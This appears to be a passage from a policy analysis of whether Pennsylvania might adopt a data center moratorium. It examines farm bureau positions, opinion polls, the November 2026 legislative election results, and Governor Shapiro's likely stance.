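The Indiana Farm Bureau has taken a milder position than Pennsylvania's. On August 22, its 236 delegates adopted a policy for 2027 that favors responsible stewardship of local resources, respect for private property rights and safeguards for local water supplies, according to AgriNews' *INFB sets 2027 policy priorities* (2026). The article does not mention a pause, and the policy's emphasis on property rights could be used to argue against one.

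Indiana's policy is better evidence of what members will support because delegates voted for it, whereas the Pennsylvania Farm Bureau's board adopted its moratorium position between annual meetings. It is unclear whether the American Farm Bureau Federation or the Ohio and Missouri farm bureaus have asked for a pause.

### What the polls measure

Most people in these polls oppose data centers, but none of the questions was about a moratorium. Inside Climate News' *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Are Talking the Talk on Data Center Regulations* reported the Quinnipiac University result, Weissert and Montoya Bryan reported the Fox News result, and WHYY reported the result from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. These news reports paraphrase the polls' wording.

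| Poll | Date (2026) | Who answered | What they opposed | Share opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | February | Pennsylvania voters | An AI data center in their community | 68%, including 53% of Republicans |
| Fox News | July | Registered voters nationwide | A data center in their area | A majority, including 60% of Republicans |
| Annenberg | Reported in August | US citizens | New data center construction | 61%, up 12 points in four months |

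The number of people each poll interviewed is unclear, so small differences between the results may mean little. The Quinnipiac poll is the most relevant to Pennsylvania but also the oldest.

Opposition to a local project is not the same as support for a statewide pause, because someone who doesn't want a data center nearby may be happy to see one built in another county. The Annenberg question comes closer to measuring support for a pause, because it was about new construction in general, but it covered the whole country. A poll that asked Pennsylvanians about a one-year pause, and mentioned the likely costs, would be much more useful to lawmakers.

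### What the November election changed

Democrats won the state Senate, turning a 27–23 Republican majority into a 26–24 Democratic one, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Data center disgust played big role in state Senate flip* (2026). They also expanded their House majority to at least 111 of the 203 seats, with four races undecided the day after the election. Shapiro easily won reelection, so Democrats will control the governorship and both chambers when the new session begins in January.

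Data centers were a major issue in several races. Brian Wrightson, a Democrat who has worked in information technology for 40 years, called them the biggest issue in northeastern Pennsylvania and said he would prefer never to see one in the state. Two other Democrats who defeated Republican senators, Mark Pinsley and Eileen Hartnett Albillar, said data centers were among the top concerns in their districts.

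Data centers could also be a problem for Democrats. In Montgomery County, the party's challenger to Republican Senator Tracy Pennycuick had to deny working for a data center developer, according to Spotlight PA (2026). His campaign said he had done temporary work for an engineering firm years after the firm consulted on an Amazon proposal.

The election results don't show that voters want a pause. Wrightson defeated Rosemary Brown, one of the few Republicans who had sponsored one. Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, had also called for a "pause" and lost badly to Shapiro, who had not. Both races involved many other issues.

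Rizzo (2026) reports in *Data Center Outrage Swept Pennsylvania Democrats Into Office* that Democrats who won Republican seats plan to prioritize regulating data centers in 2027. They could do this without voting for a moratorium, by passing the House's earlier bills or putting the GRID standards into law.

### Could a pause pass in 2027?

Supporters will have to reintroduce Senate Bill 1359, because unpassed bills don't carry over into the new session. The change in control will help them, since Democrats will now decide which bills reach a Senate vote. Senator Jay Costa, who is expected to lead the chamber, complained that Republicans had ignored more than 200 bills passed by the House.

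A bill needs 26 votes in the Senate, and Democrats hold exactly 26 seats. If one Democrat voted no, supporters would need a Republican vote. Some Democrats probably would vote no on a three-year moratorium. The nine senators who voted against Brown's amendment in committee probably included Democrats.

Party leaders weren't asking for a pause in January 2026 either, as the previous session entered its second year. Leaders of both parties largely supported building more data centers, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. Joe Pittman, then the Republican Senate majority leader, wanted "responsible growth" and worried mainly about whether there would be enough electricity. Public opposition has grown since then, and party leaders may have become less supportive.

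Shapiro is the larger obstacle. *With a Trifecta, Pennsylvania Democrats Would Pass Energy Reforms* (Seal, 2026) suggested before the election that he might be "the limiting factor" even if his party won the Senate. The order is his alternative to a moratorium, and in August his office still described Pennsylvania as "open for business". The priorities he listed the day after the election did not include data centers. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 34 senators and 136 representatives.

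Shapiro also has allies who prefer the order to a pause. Rob Bair, the building trades leader who has warned against a moratorium, praised the order as "reasonable" and said it gives responsible developers a way to build. The state association of township supervisors welcomed the rule on local approval. The Pennsylvania Chamber of Business and Industry supports "responsible data center investment" as an economic opportunity, according to its *Gov. Shapiro Announces Updated GRID Standards for Data Center Development*. Shapiro would probably lose some of this support if he signed a moratorium.

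But his position has already changed a lot since he promoted Amazon's plans in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described data centers as a vulnerability for him, particularly among Democrats, whose presidential nomination he may seek in 2028. If opposition keeps growing, he could decide that a short pause like New York's is safer.

A bill letting municipalities impose their own pauses, like the two bills the legislature considered in 2026, would have a better chance of passing than a statewide moratorium. Shapiro's staff argue that siting decisions belong to local governments, and such a bill would give those governments more control without closing the whole state to developers. Local pauses could protect farms only in the townships that adopted them, and a neighboring township might decline because it wanted the tax revenue.

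If lawmakers take up a statewide pause, they will probably shorten it and exempt projects that already have their main permits. The legislature tends to pass its most important bills around the state budget, which is due at the end of June. A pause might therefore not take effect until the summer of 2027, so developers could avoid it by filing applications in the roughly six months before then, unless the law also covered pending applications.
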